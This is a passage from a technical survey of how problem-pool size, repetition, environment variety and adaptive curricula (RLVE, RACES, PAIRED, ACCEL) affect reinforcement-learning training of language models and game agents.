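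The weak effect of batch composition is not evidence that a small problem pool is enough, because the number of problems per batch is separate from the size of the pool and doesn't determine how often each problem repeats. The easier set has about 6,000 problems. In the example with 8 rollouts per problem, 4,096 updates with 32 problems each make 131,072 visits, so each problem comes up about 22 times. With 512 rollouts per problem and the same 32 problems per batch, there are only 2,048 visits, and about two thirds of the pool never comes up.

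Cheng and colleagues tested the size of the problem pool separately. With 6,000 problems, validation scores kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem. With 500 problems, 256 rollouts worked best, and 512 led to overfitting and lower scores. Roughly a million rollouts averages about 175 per problem in the larger pool and about 2,100 in the smaller one. Changing the group size only changes how training groups those rollouts.

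A fixed pool also explains why the best number of rollouts can rise with the budget here, while the best number of examples per task stayed constant in the theory of Cioba and colleagues. In that theory, a larger budget adds new tasks. When the pool is fixed, the extra rollouts can only be used on the problems already in it.

The mix of difficulties in the pool matters too. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, it forgot how to solve many easier ones. Replacing half of the pool with moderately difficult problems prevented most of the forgetting and only slightly reduced performance on the hard ones. Adding very easy problems did not help and sometimes did harm.

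### Repeating the most useful problems

If problems of medium difficulty teach the most, it seems sensible to repeat those more often. Baroian and Berger's method does this by saving, after each update, the problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It can then fill up to three quarters of later batches from this store, starting with the problems whose solve rate is closest to 50%. A problem must wait ten updates before it returns and can return at most fifteen times. The method stores only the question, so the model writes new answers each time.

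Baroian and Berger tested this method on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. The method used fewer rollouts on problems that the model never solved, and accuracy on six mathematics tests rose faster at first. But accuracy also levelled off earlier than with ordinary sampling, and the advantage disappeared. In two of the three comparisons, ordinary sampling eventually settled about two percentage points higher.

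Baroian and Berger suspect that their settings repeated a small group of problems too aggressively. That would fit the overfitting that Tan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues saw, but Baroian and Berger ran each setting only once and did not vary the settings on these models. The early gain also comes partly from saving time, since the method avoids generating answers the model can't learn from, and it shrank when they added more processors for generating answers. This kind of repetition looks worthwhile for a short training run on difficult problems, but a longer run probably needs a larger share of new problems.

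### Training on one problem

The most extreme result comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, filling every batch with 128 copies of it. The model wrote eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 answers per update. It had already trained heavily on mathematics before this experiment.

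| Training problems | Score on MATH500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The second problem in the two-problem run asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. It also worked well on its own, though it is not especially hard. The starting model could usually do everything except the final cube root, and the rewarded answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong (the correct value is about 12.7). The problem can hardly have taught the model the mathematics it needed for the tests.

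When the model trained only on the sail problem, its accuracy on that problem approached 100% within 100 updates, but its average test score rose by another 3.4 points over the next 1,440. A model learns nothing from a problem it always solves, but this one may still have been making occasional mistakes. If it were right 99% of the time, about ten of the 128 groups in each batch would still contain one. Wang and colleagues also gave the model a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which helped. After about 1,400 updates, or 1.4 million answers to the same problem, the model overfitted. Its reasoning on the sail problem became a mix of correct steps and multilingual gibberish, while its answers to the test problems remained readable and accurate.

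Almost every other problem tested also raised the MATH500 score by at least 30 points, except those that the model could hardly ever solve. Training on a geometry problem could improve performance on algebra. But some of the gain came from learning to present the final answer in the form that the checker expects, as it did with training on the full set. With the bonus for varied choices but no reward for correctness, the score rose by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from the single problem in the table. Much of the improvement must therefore come from drawing out abilities that the model already had.

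Baroian and Berger found the same effect by accident. They trained a Qwen2.5-Math model on the same 32 problems in every update, and it did at least as well as a model trained on 13,000. They took this as a warning that experiments on that model could not show whether one way of choosing problems is better than another, so they used different models for their main results.

### Does the model already know the answers?

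One explanation for such results is that the model's original training data contained the test problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews experiments in which training with random or incorrect rewards, or on one example, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B far more than models from the OLMo2 and Llama3 families. It attributes the difference to overlap between Qwen's original training data and the tests.

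Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, checked for this overlap by giving models the first part of a test problem and asking them to continue it. After seeing 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21% of the MATH500 problems word for word and Llama-3.1-8B about 4%, so some leakage is likely. But neither model could exactly complete any problem in Operation, a set of logic tasks, and random rewards still raised Qwen's score there from 27% to 54% and Llama's from 60% to 69%.

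They propose instead that these shortcuts work when the model is already capable of the task. They measure capability by letting the model answer each problem several times and counting how many problems it solves at least once. Both models did well on Operation by this measure, even though they had not seen the problems. Where a model was weak, training on one example or with unreliable rewards helped little, while ordinary training still worked. On a varied collection of logic puzzles, for example, correct rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while random rewards raised it only to 10.2%.

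Wu and colleagues have the stronger case because leakage cannot explain the gains on Operation, though it may still inflate scores on popular mathematics tests. Either way, training on one problem is enough mainly when the model needs little new knowledge. Wu and colleagues also found that training on a single example generally helped with the type of task it came from, so one kind of logic puzzle cannot replace all the others.

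### A teacher instead of a checker

A model can also learn a lot from a few problems when the training signal comes from another model. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model assigns a probability to each word in them. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which does not require checking whether the final answer is correct.

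In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on different numbers of problems while keeping its total at 3,840 answers. The student was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The student initially scored 15.5 on four competition tests. Training on 3,840 problems, with one answer to each, raised the score to 46.8. Training on one problem, with 3,840 answers, raised it to 44.7. One problem, at a reuse factor of 3,840, thus gave about 94% of the improvement that 3,840 problems gave.

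This is far beyond the limit that Tan and colleagues found, but the student also gets much more information from each answer. A checker gives one number for a whole page of reasoning, whereas the teacher gives feedback on every word, even when all the answers are correct. The run also used fewer than 4,000 answers, compared with more than a million in the experiment on the sail problem.

The choice of problem made a large difference. In a programming experiment, the student started at 53.3 and scored between 50.0 and 61.4 after training on a single problem, depending on which one was used, so at least one problem made it worse. In another comparison, training on 48 problems from a difficult mathematics collection produced a score of 42.8, compared with 31.1 for 48 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. For a smaller student, training on four problems from one source matched training on 3,840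 from another.

Wang and colleagues then mixed four of the difficult problems with 44 school problems from GSM8K. The score was 40.0, the same as with the four difficult problems alone, so the extra problems added nothing that the tests measured. However, elaborate methods for choosing problems were not consistently better than drawing them at random from a suitable collection. The result of training on a single problem depends heavily on luck, and using a few dozen random problems is an easy way to reduce that risk.

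### Why repetition costs so little here

If a language model writes eight answers each time it uses a problem, a reuse factor of 25 means 200 attempts at each problem. In CoinRun, the platform game from an earlier section, an attempt took about 128 steps when levels never repeated. If attempts took as long in the other runs, each level in the set of 4,000 received about 500 attempts. The deeper network trained on that set still solved 96% of new levels. By this count, the language models of Tan and colleagues did not clearly tolerate repetition better than an agent that learned a game from scratch.

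Language models can improve at other mathematics problems after training on just one, but no game agent learned to play new levels from a single level, however long it practised. Pretrained knowledge is the best-supported explanation for this difference. The language model has already seen algebra, geometry and worked solutions, and reinforcement learning on the sail problem can make it use them more reliably. Habits such as working step by step apply to almost any mathematics problem, whereas the route through one maze is of little use in the next. The failures also fit this explanation, since training on a single problem did not help when the model could not solve it or was weak at the whole type of task.

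Fresh rollouts probably help too, since each visit to a problem can produce new solutions and new mistakes. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because game agents also produce new rollouts at every visit and still memorize small sets of levels. Fresh rollouts may matter more for language models because a page of reasoning can vary in more useful ways than a run through a short level. None of the comparisons here isolates the effect of fresh rollouts by training for equally long on stored answers.

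The tests may also understate the harm of repeating problems. Tan and colleagues measured the effect of repetition using held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, and Cheng and colleagues also took their main validation problems from their training source. Scores on such problems can be misleading. In small-batch runs by Khatri and colleagues, they kept rising while scores on separate tests stopped improving.

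For mathematics, adding another problem of the same kind therefore saves hardly any rollouts when there are already a few thousand suitable problems and the reuse factor is below about 25. How many rollouts a problem from a different field saves is a separate question. More mathematics did not improve scores on the logic puzzles of Tan and colleagues, while training on logic puzzles raised the score of Wu and colleagues' Qwen model by 41 points.

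## Language models: training in more kinds of environment

After the first few thousand problems, training on more mathematics improves a model's mathematical ability only slightly, and in experiments by Tan and colleagues it did not improve performance on logic puzzles. Several groups have therefore trained models on more kinds of task instead, some while keeping the total amount of training fixed.

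### What a verifiable environment contains

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) builds each environment from three parts: a template for the question, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. In its sorting environment, the template is an instruction to put a list of numbers in ascending order. The generator picks roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers, where d is the difficulty level, so the list has three numbers at level 0, eight at level 10 and twenty at level 20. The checker sorts the list itself and counts the positions the model got right. If x of N are right, the reward is (x/N)^10, so swapping two numbers in a list of ten cuts the reward from 1 to about 0.11.

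The model is not allowed to run code, so it has to sort the list by reasoning in writing. The aim is to practise the reasoning, as a pupil practises long multiplication without a calculator, even though a sorting program would do the job better.

Some checkers can verify an answer without solving the problem. For integration, the generator picks a function and differentiates it to produce the problem, and the checker differentiates the model's answer and compares the results. For Sudoku, the generator blanks out cells in a finished grid, and the checker only applies the rules. Such environments can set problems that their own programs could not solve in a reasonable time.

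### From one environment to 256

Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand, adapting many from programming contests. They set 50 aside at random and generated 50 problems from each, for a test set of 2,500 problems of kinds not used in training. They made four training sets from the remaining environments, each containing the smaller ones. The first has only multiplication. The second adds division, sorting and a mathematical game. The third has 16 environments, and the fourth has 256.

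They trained four models on each set with the same settings. One was a general model with 7 billion parameters, and the other three were smaller models that had already learned to reason at length. For all four, accuracy on the unseen environments rose as the set grew.

In a run of 400 updates with 128 problems each, a single environment supplies all 51,200 problems, while each of 256 environments supplies about 200. The multiplication environment can generate as many new problems as training needs, so the better transfer from training on many environments came from the number of kinds of environment, not from less repetition or more data.

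There was only one set of each size, though, and a different single environment might have transferred better than multiplication. Some test environments also have close relatives in the largest training set. For example, the set of 256 contains other versions of the skyscraper and countdown puzzles used for testing, while the set of 16 contains no version of either. Part of the improvement may come from this overlap, so a designer whose target resembles nothing in the collection should expect less improvement.

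### Raising the difficulty as the model improves

All four sets used *adaptive difficulty*. Each environment starts at level 0 and has its own range of levels, from which it draws problems at random. After the model has given at least 128 answers at the top level, the training program checks whether 90% or more were correct. If so, it adds a harder level, and if not, it restarts the count. The range never covers more than four levels, so an environment that has reached level 10 draws from levels 7 to 10.

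The threshold of 90% may look late, since a problem teaches most when the model solves it about half the time. But the model writes sixteen answers to each problem, and at 90% accuracy about 81% of such groups still contain a mistake to learn from. (Methods that select instances by regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's, have a similar aim, and the next section covers them.)

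Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with fixed ranges by training the 7-billion-parameter model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. With difficulty levels 0 and 1, the model mastered all the problems and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were unsuitable and progress was slow. Adaptive difficulty did about as well as a range of 0 to 20, or better, even though that range matched the test exactly, which a designer could not normally arrange.

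One could tune a fixed range by hand for a single environment, but doing so for hundreds would be impractical. When the four models trained on all 256 environments, the top levels after 400 updates ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all these levels but gave worse results for every model. A level means something different in each environment, so training on a large collection probably requires an automatic rule of this kind to benefit from the variety.

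### New environments or more of the old data

A second experiment began with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that had already been trained for more than 20,000 H100 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects. Its scores had stopped rising. Zeng and colleagues trained it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 more GPU-hours, and its average score on six outside tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Another team had continued training the same model on its old data for 3,600 GPU-hours and gained 0.49 points.

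This is good evidence that models learn something in the environments that is useful outside that collection. It is weaker evidence that variety helps, because the old data were exhausted and any new set of suitable problems might have helped. The environments also adapted their difficulty, unlike the old data, and the two teams may have used different training settings.

A further comparison removes two of these problems. Both runs started from the same model, which had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning, and used the same settings. One trained on the 400 environments and the other on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. The model trained on the environments scored about two points higher on average. It did better on programming, logic and most of the mathematics tests, even though DeepMath-103K contains only mathematics. The runs still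 differed in both variety and adaptive difficulty, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. The nested sets are a better test of variety because they all used the same difficulty rule.

### One environment or four

The split can also be tested with a fixed number of problems. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, trained one model on 20,000 problems from a single environment and another model on 5,000 problems from each of four environments, including the first. In the first environment, the model writes a program from a description and some examples of inputs and outputs. In two of the others, it reads a program and either predicts the output for a given input or finds an input that produces a given output. In the last, it finds an input that exposes a bug.

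The model trained in four environments did significantly better than the model trained in one on mathematics, which neither training set contained. In programming, it solved slightly fewer problems with one attempt at each but more with ten, even though only a quarter of its practice was in writing programs. Only training in the single environment made the model better at easy programming problems but worse at medium ones.

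Some of the benefit may also come from a better mix of difficulties. The generated program-writing problems were mostly easy, and the model trained on fewer of them when the budget was spread over four environments.

Sancaktar and colleagues also trained one model on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and another on 81,000. Performance levelled off early in both runs, and the larger set did not improve it in proportion to its size. Llama, a second model family, did better on mathematics after training on the 20,000 problems from four environments than after training on the 25,000 real ones. This fits the mathematics results in the previous section.

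### Joining old environments into new ones

If new kinds of task are what help, it would be convenient to make them without writing new programs. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this by joining environments whose inputs and outputs fit together. If one environment turns a list into a shorter list and another turns a list into a number, the first can feed its output to the second. The programs can compute the right answer at every step, so the joined environment needs no new checker.

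Their method, RACES, turns such combinations into four types of problem. The model may have to work through a chain of steps in order, with a reward equal to the share of steps it gets right before its first mistake. It may have to solve several unrelated problems in one answer. It may be given the starting value, the final value and the shuffled steps, and have to find an order that works. The hardest type adds steps that do not belong. If every output fitted every input, 50 environments would give 2,450 ordered pairs and 117,600 ordered triples, but in practice many do not fit.

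Xiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 6,400 problems in each of four conditions. They left out the hardest type because the model almost never solved it. They tested the model on mathematics, programming, logic, long documents and instruction following. Its average score before training was 49.2.

| Environments in the pool | Used separately | Joined together |
|---|---|---|
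| 50 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| 300 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

Adding 250 separate environments raised the average by only 0.2 points, whereas Zeng and colleagues found steady gains. But Zeng and colleagues went from 1 environment to 256, which includes the range where each addition probably matters most, while Xiang and colleagues started at 50, already past that range. The tests also differ, because Xiang and colleagues used outside tests, where scores are harder to raise than on unseen puzzles from the same collection. Their 6,400 problems were also spread over 300 environments, which left only about 21 for each.

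The separate environments may also have become too easy. Training rewards rose faster with them than with the joined ones, but the average test score levelled off at about 50.5, while the test score with joined environments kept rising. Joining makes problems harder as well as more varied, so it may provide some of the benefit that Zeng and colleagues got from adaptive difficulty. It also leads to longer answers, so the joined conditions must have used more computation, even though all four conditions had equal numbers of problems and updates.

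A smaller test suggests that variety in what the model has to do with a chain helps, in addition to any effect of longer chains. Using only the first type of problem, Xiang and colleagues trained models on chains of fixed length, from two steps to six. The scores ranged from 50.7 to 51.2, too narrow a range to identify a best length, and all were below the 51.9 achieved with the mixture of problem types. If longer chains were the whole explanation, length would probably have affected the scores more.

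### Agents that use tools and websites

In every environment discussed so far, the model is given a question and returns one answer. In their position paper, Zhang and colleagues count a new goal with a new checker as a new task rather than a new environment if the way of interacting stays the same. By that standard, sorting and Sudoku arguably belong to one environment. Environments for tool-using agents differ more, because each can have its own commands, data and consequences for a wrong step.

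*Agent-World* (2026) covers the widest range of environment counts, training models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and testing them on four sets of tool-use tasks. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environment training to 38.5% with the full collection. Gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that. Scores on one set of tasks, which involves searching the web, rose from 7% to 47%, accounting for about half of the rise in the average.

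Smaller collections show the same flattening. *ToolVerse* (2026) reports that going from 100 environments to 422 raised the score on one standard test of tool use from 35.0% to 37.5%. In *EnvFactory* (2026), three sizes of Qwen3 model improved as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 to 85, but the last ten helped less. The paper suggests that the later environments may have repeated the tool logic of earlier ones.

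These curves mix the effects of variety and volume, because a larger collection of environments usually contains more tasks. *CUA-Gym* (2026) separates the two for agents that operate a computer. It compares training on 3,000 recorded attempts from 10 simulated environments (about 300 each) with training on 3,000 from 80 environments (about 38 each). The wider set gave modestly better results. Increasing the number of attempts from the 80 environments to 6,000 also helped. The models learned by copying a stronger model, because repeating reinforcement learning for every setting would have required too many resources. This is probably one reason why fixed-budget comparisons are so rare for agents.

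Other work shows that agents can transfer what they learn, but does not measure how many environments they need. One stage of training in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses about 2,000 tasks filtered from a pool of 1,000 synthetic tool environments. This stage raised the language model's scores on two outside tests of tool use by 7.8 and 9.8 points, while its scores on mathematics, science and programming held steady or rose slightly. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports transfer across text games, household tasks and software repair. Part of that claim is that the same training recipe works in all three, which is a weaker result than a single trained agent working in all three.

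According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement of February 2026, the model's improvement over Qwen3 from training after the initial text stage came mainly from expanding reinforcement learning to almost every task and environment the team could think of. The team also made the environments harder and more general, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the number of environments alone. The team measured progress by the model's average rank on five agent tests, which shows whether it overtook other models but not by how many points.

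### When environments get in each other's way

The main evidence against simply adding environments comes from *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, whose models play games and solve puzzles from pictures. As the opening section described, success fell in the largest collections even when every environment got the same amount of practice. Another experiment in the paper divided 7,680 training samples among different collections and tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 30 unseen environments.

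| Training environments | Samples in each | Success on one-step tasks | Score on multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | about 45 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen at random across categories | 256 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen for coverage | 256 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Training on all 170 environments gave similar results to training on a random 30, and both left the model slightly worse at multi-step tasks than before. Which 30 environments the model trained on mattered much more than the number of environments.

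To choose the better set, the researchers recorded attempts in every environment and had GPT-5 break them into abilities, such as finding the position of a target. They then added environments one at a time. Each candidate scored points for abilities the set did not yet cover, and lost points for resembling an environment already in the set. It also lost points for conflict, which the researchers measured by comparing the changes that each pair of environments would make to the model's weights. If the two changes point in opposite directions, training on one environment partly undoes training on the other. Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 main abilities. Without the conflict penalty, the gain over the untrained model on unseen environments shrank from 40% to 3%.

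This procedure puts into practice the condition in Du and colleagues' theory that training tasks must reach every relevant direction. The theory has no conflict penalty because it assumes that all tasks share the same useful features and that a model can learn them together.

Conflict seems to be worse with pictures than with text. The researchers made a text version of the same environments and compared one model trained on the whole mixture with separate models trained on one environment each. Mixing lowered the average score by 1.3% with text and by 10.7% with pictures. The rules were identical, so the extra loss must come from reading the state of the game from an image, which these models did poorly. This helps explain why Zeng and colleagues, whose environments use only text, saw steady gains.

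Adaptive difficulty helped here too. The researchers gave the model written hints about the picture and the rules, withdrew them as it improved, and gradually made the puzzles larger. With these changes, the multi-step score of the model trained on the selected set rose from 12.2 to 16.8. Some of the apparent harm from adding environments may therefore come from environments in which a model almost never succeeds.

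### What environments cost, and what can go wrong

The 250 extra environments in the RACES comparison would cost about $1,000 at He and colleagues' price for an automatically built environment. Human work costs far more. Zeng and colleagues point out that DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 hours of processor time to build, and say their own environments are much cheaper. But they give no cost for the labour of writing 400 environments by hand, which they describe as substantial.

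They had tried using language models for this work. Some of the questions were ambiguous, the generators did not reliably produce valid and varied problems, and the checkers could not handle every form an answer might take. The models also had trouble inventing problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, which are among the most valuable.

Xiang and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write some of their 300 environments. To test quality, they generated twenty problems from each environment, had the same model solve them several times, and required the checker to accept more than 95% of the answers. This removes many ambiguous questions and broken checkers. It also removes any environment that is too hard for Claude, and it cannot catch a mistake that the checker and Claude share. A pool that passes this test may be correct but too easy, which would be consistent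 with the early plateau in their results.

A checker can work as written and still reward the wrong thing. In one of the counting environments of Zeng and colleagues, the reward is the smaller of the model's answer and the true answer divided by the larger, raised to the tenth power, so an answer that is 5% too low earns about 0.6. This partial credit helps a struggling model learn, but it also rewards estimating instead of counting. A loophole that many environments share acts like the error β² in the survey formula, so adding environments does not reduce it.

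Another way to avoid writing faulty checkers is to reuse existing ones. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of software around an existing environment to change what the agent encounters. In a simulated house where the task is to put a clean mug on the desk, the layer can hide the mug in a drawer, shorten the description of the room, or remove the command that moves the agent straight to an object. The original checker still checks whether the mug is on the desk. By the definitions of Zhang and colleagues, hiding the mug makes a new task, while removing a command makes a new environment. A second program analyzes the agent's attempts to find a weakness and designs changes that target it.

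The main results do not involve training in the sense used so far, because the model's weights stay fixed. Instead, software extracts written advice, called skills, from the agent's attempts, and the agent reads this advice in later tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the agent solved 47.7% of problems without skills. With skills from 300 environments, it solved 54.8% when the environments were reshaped, 52.1% when they were the originals and 50.4% when another program had generated them. These figures suggest that the fit between an environment and the agent's weaknesses matters as well as the number of environments. However, the comparison matches the number of environments, not the number of attempts, and reshaping needs extra attempts to diagnose the agent and try out each change.

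Huang and colleagues ran a smaller test with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the simulated house, training in reshaped environments raised success on familiar types of task from 81.4% to 87.9%. On unfamiliar types, success fell slightly, from 89.6% to 88.8%, so this test provides no evidence that reshaping improves generalization to them.

### Cheap repetition and valuable variety

These results are consistent with the previous section, where a few thousand mathematics problems, used up to 25 times each, did about as well as 50,000. Tan and colleagues tested their models on new problems from the same collection, while Zeng and colleagues used kinds of problem that the model had never practised. Their model trained on multiplication had no need to repeat a problem, but it still transferred less well than models trained on a broader set.

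Whether to add new problems of a familiar kind or new kinds of problem therefore depends on what the model is for. A team that wants a general agent should probably spend on environments first and accept some repetition inside each, but one that only wants a model to do school algebra has little reason to pay for puzzles and simulated websites. With 50 environments of 100 problems each, using every problem 25 times would give 125,000 uses, far more than Xiang and colleagues needed in their runs.

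None of these studies varies repetition and the number of environments together, so it is unknown whether the limit of about 25 would hold in such a mixture. An experiment could keep the total fixed, use each problem 1, 5 or 25 times, and draw the problems from 1, 16 or 256 environments. It would test every model on new problems from its training environments and on unseen environments. If repetition lowers scores on unseen environments before it lowers scores on the new problems, the tests used for mathematics have failed to detect some of the harm from repetition.

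The question matters little in practice for puzzles, because a generator can make new problems at almost no cost, so none need repeating. It matters for software repair and office work, where each task needs its own files and check. At He and colleagues' prices, such a task costs nine times as much as a rollout, so repeating tasks could free a good part of the budget for new environments.

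## Methods that choose or generate environments during training

Many instances are not worth even one rollout, because the agent already solves them every time or because no agent could. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) measured how common this is by having partly trained agents attempt random levels of a navigation task. Each level received a *learnability* score of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on it. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and is 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. Averaged over training, random levels scored 0.01, or 4% of the maximum. The median success rate was 99%, so the agent had already mastered most of these levels.

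*Unsupervised environment design* methods automatically choose or generate instances in response to the agent's current ability. Despite the name, most of them vary the levels within one environment without changing its rules. The adaptive difficulty of Zeng and colleagues is a simple related method. The usual baseline is domain randomization, which draws every level at random and so uses none of the budget to choose levels. The other methods use part of the budget to find out which levels are worth practising. If half of all rollouts go towards this, the agent must learn at least twice as much from each remaining rollout as from a random one for the method to do as well as domain randomization.

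### Regret in two mazes

Most of these methods look for levels with high *regret*, which is the best achievable return on a level minus the return the agent gets. In the mazes many of these studies use, reaching the goal in T steps earns 1 − T/250, and failing earns 0. Suppose a wall surrounds the goal in maze A. In maze B the shortest route takes 25 steps, and the agent finds it in one attempt out of three and otherwise fails.

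| Maze | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (solvable) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A generator that minimizes the agent's return chooses maze A, where there is nothing to learn, while one that maximizes regret chooses maze B. Regret is also about zero in a maze the agent has mastered, so maximizing it avoids both mazes with nothing to learn and mazes the agent can already solve well.

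Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, compared two objectives for training a second network that applied disruptive forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They limited these forces at first and then removed the limits. When the second network was trained to minimize the robot's reward, the reward fell to zero and stayed there, whereas the task remained solvable when the network was trained to maximize regret.

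A *minimax regret* policy is one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy can succeed on every solvable level, and success always yields clearly more reward than failure, a minimax regret policy will also succeed on all of them. Training for a high average reward on random levels doesn't guarantee this, because a policy can have a high average and still fail on rare levels.

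The difficulty is that nobody usually knows the best achievable return on a newly generated level, so each method has to estimate it.

### PAIRED: an adversary and two agents

Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by comparing two agents. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks at once. An *adversary* builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time. The *protagonist*, which is the agent the designer wants, attempts the maze several times, and so does a second agent, the *antagonist*. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. PAIRED then updates all three networks, rewarding the adversary and the antagonist for high regret and the protagonist for low regret, and the adversary builds another maze.

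In an impossible maze both agents score zero, so the adversary gets no reward. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist solves quickly and the protagonist fails. These tend to be the easiest mazes that the protagonist can't yet solve, because quicker solutions score higher. Once the protagonist can solve them, the adversary has to build harder ones to get any reward.

Across five training runs, PAIRED's protagonist agents solved a human-designed labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%, while agents trained with domain randomization solved neither.

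PAIRED needs a lot of compute, because half of the agents' rollouts train an antagonist that the designer will discard, and the adversary needs training as well. The regret estimate also depends on how good the antagonist is. If neither agent can solve a solvable maze, the maze's estimated regret is zero. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports a different failure in a car-racing game. The adversary learned to build simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist ended up unable to drive the game's ordinary tracks. The minimax regret guarantee holds only if all three networks reach an equilibrium in which none can improve by changing alone, and training may not reach one.

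### Robust prioritized level replay: a buffer of hard levels

Jiang and colleagues' method, robust prioritized level replay, works without the adversary or the second agent. It generates levels at random and stores those with the highest estimated regret in a buffer. Before each rollout, the program makes a weighted random choice between generating a new level and replaying one from the buffer. The agent attempts a new level without learning from it, and the level enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough to displace another. When choosing a level to replay, the program favours those with high estimated regret and those it has not used for a while. The agent trains on the replayed level, and the program updates its regret estimate for that level.

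An earlier version also trained the agent on the new levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that doing so can weaken the guarantee. Suppose returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, and a fraction q of training uses random levels. At equilibrium, the agent's worst regret can exceed the lowest possible value by up to

2(B⁺ − B⁻)q.

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and q is one half, this allowance is 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The allowance is zero when q is zero, which is why the robust version does not train the agent on random levels.

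One of their estimates of regret compares the agent's best past return on a level, R_max, with the return that the agent's value network predicts from each state, V(s_t), averaged over the T steps of a rollout:

(1/T) × Σ (R_max − V(s_t)).

The method needs no second agent, but it now uses rollouts on new levels only to score those levels. Jiang and colleagues chose new and old levels equally often, so about half of all rollouts did not update the agent.

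### ACCEL: editing levels that were useful before

Random search becomes less efficient as levels get more complicated, since few random arrangements of blocks form an interesting maze. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore build on levels the search has already found. Their method, ACCEL, adds a step to robust prioritized level replay. After the agent trains on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few random edits to that level, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal. The agent attempts the edited level without learning from it, and the level enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough. This assumes that small edits usually change regret only a little, so edited versions of a useful level are often useful too.

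ACCEL can start from empty rooms and edit them repeatedly into complicated mazes. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested agents on twelve unfamiliar mazes after 20,000 updates, with five runs per method. The average success rate was 62% with domain randomization, 71% with robust prioritized level replay and 90% with ACCEL. The training mazes were 15 by 15 cells. In a 51-by-51 maze, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for agents trained with robust prioritized level replay.

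The editing itself seems to produce the improvement. In a shorter experiment, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edited levels with an equal number of new random ones, and success fell from 79% to 58%.

ACCEL uses environment steps to score levels as well as to train the agent. In the maze experiment it used 369 million steps. Based on the published settings, about 164 million of these trained the agent, another 164 million scored edited levels, and 41 million scored new random levels. Robust prioritized level replay used 327 million steps for the same number of updates, so its comparison with ACCEL is nearly fair. Domain randomization needs only the 164 million training steps for that many updates, so it could have made about twice as many with the budget the other methods had.

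### Do the gains survive at equal cost?

Jiang and colleagues gave every method 250 million steps, including the steps that robust prioritized level replay uses for scoring. They ran each method ten times, with training mazes of up to 25 blocks. The table gives average scores, out of 1, on eight unfamiliar mazes.

| Method | Steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 250 million | 0.2 |
| Domain randomization | 250 million | 0.4 |
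| Prioritized level replay, original version | 250 million | 0.5 |
| Prioritized level replay, robust version | 250 million | 0.6 |
| Prioritized level replay, robust version | 500 million | 0.7 |

With the same number of steps, the robust version beat domain randomization by 0.2, even though it made only half as many updates. The standard error of its score was about 0.1, so this is fairly good evidence that the benefit of scoring outweighed the loss of updates. PAIRED did worse than random levels.

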